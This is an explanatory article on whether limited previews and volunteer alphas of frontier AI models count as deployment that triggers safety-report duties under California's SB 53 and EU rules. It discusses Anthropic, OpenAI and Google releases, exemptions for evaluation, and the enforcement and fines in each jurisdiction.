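Gated previews are harder to classify because partners are often both testers and customers. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing paid for Claude Mythos Preview, or used credits, and looked for flaws in their own software. Evaluating the model was at most a side effect, so the preview looks like deployment. OpenAI could make a better case that its limited preview of GPT-5.6 was testing, since one aim was to learn whether the safeguards interrupted legitimate work. But its partners were using the model for that work,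 and OpenAI limited access because of a government request, not a testing plan.

A government's involvement doesn't remove the duty to report. A contract between a federal body and a developer overrides SB 53 only where the two strictly conflict, and a request to limit a release is not a contract. A developer can remove details from a published report to protect national security or its own cybersecurity, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself.

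### An alpha with 5,000 volunteers

The alpha is the hardest case to decide. Suppose OpenAI carried out the plan it announced after the GPT-4o episode and invited 5,000 volunteers to try a new model. OpenAI could say that it had created the group only to get feedback, that the volunteers knew this, and that it would close the alpha before launch. A critic could reply that OpenAI had put the model in the volunteers' ordinary ChatGPT accounts, where they used it for homework, recipes and personal problems, and that most never sent a comment.

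Whether an alpha counts as deployment should depend on its design. Volunteers who work through set tasks and fill in a form are evaluating the model, but if the developer only adds the model to the volunteers' menu and hopes for comments, they are mostly using it. This is awkward for developers, because the second design reveals much more about how ordinary people will use the model but is also more likely to require a report.

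There is a reasonable case for exempting alphas. The reports are about catastrophic misuse, and a small group is much less likely to include someone who would attempt it. If one person in 100,000 would try, a group of 5,000 has about a 5% chance of including such a person, while a group of a million would almost certainly include several. The developer also knows who its volunteers are and can remove them. But a large developer should have finished testing a model for dangerous abilities before giving it to 5,000 outside volunteers, and if it has, summarizing the results takes little work. A developer that isn't sure whether its alpha counts would be wise to publish a summary.

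### How developers have handled the question

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both avoided the question of whether a gated preview counts as deployment by publishing system cards as soon as they opened their previews of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. Neither company conceded the point by doing so, since both had published such cards before any law required them. OpenAI promised more test results for the broad release, but that doesn't suggest a breach of SB 53, because the law requires summaries of the assessments a developer has made under its own framework and doesn't list the tests it must run.

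Google's Gemini 4 Carbon could be a harder case. If Google published its safety report only when it opened the model to subscribers, 13 days after the first security specialists got access, it would have to rely on the exception for evaluation. Google said it limited the release to evaluate safeguards and gather feedback, which is close to the wording of SB 53. Whether evaluation was the primary purpose would depend on what the specialists did with the model in those 13 days, which only Google and the specialists know.

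To judge whether SB 53 covers any given preview, outsiders need to know whether the model used more than 10^26 operations in training, which companies often don't disclose. They also need to know the terms on which testers got access. Employees are best placed to complain, and SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

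In California, only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, so a user of a preview can't bring a case to find out what "primary purpose" means. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California, so a developer unsure how the law treats its preview risks a much larger fine in Europe if it guesses wrong.
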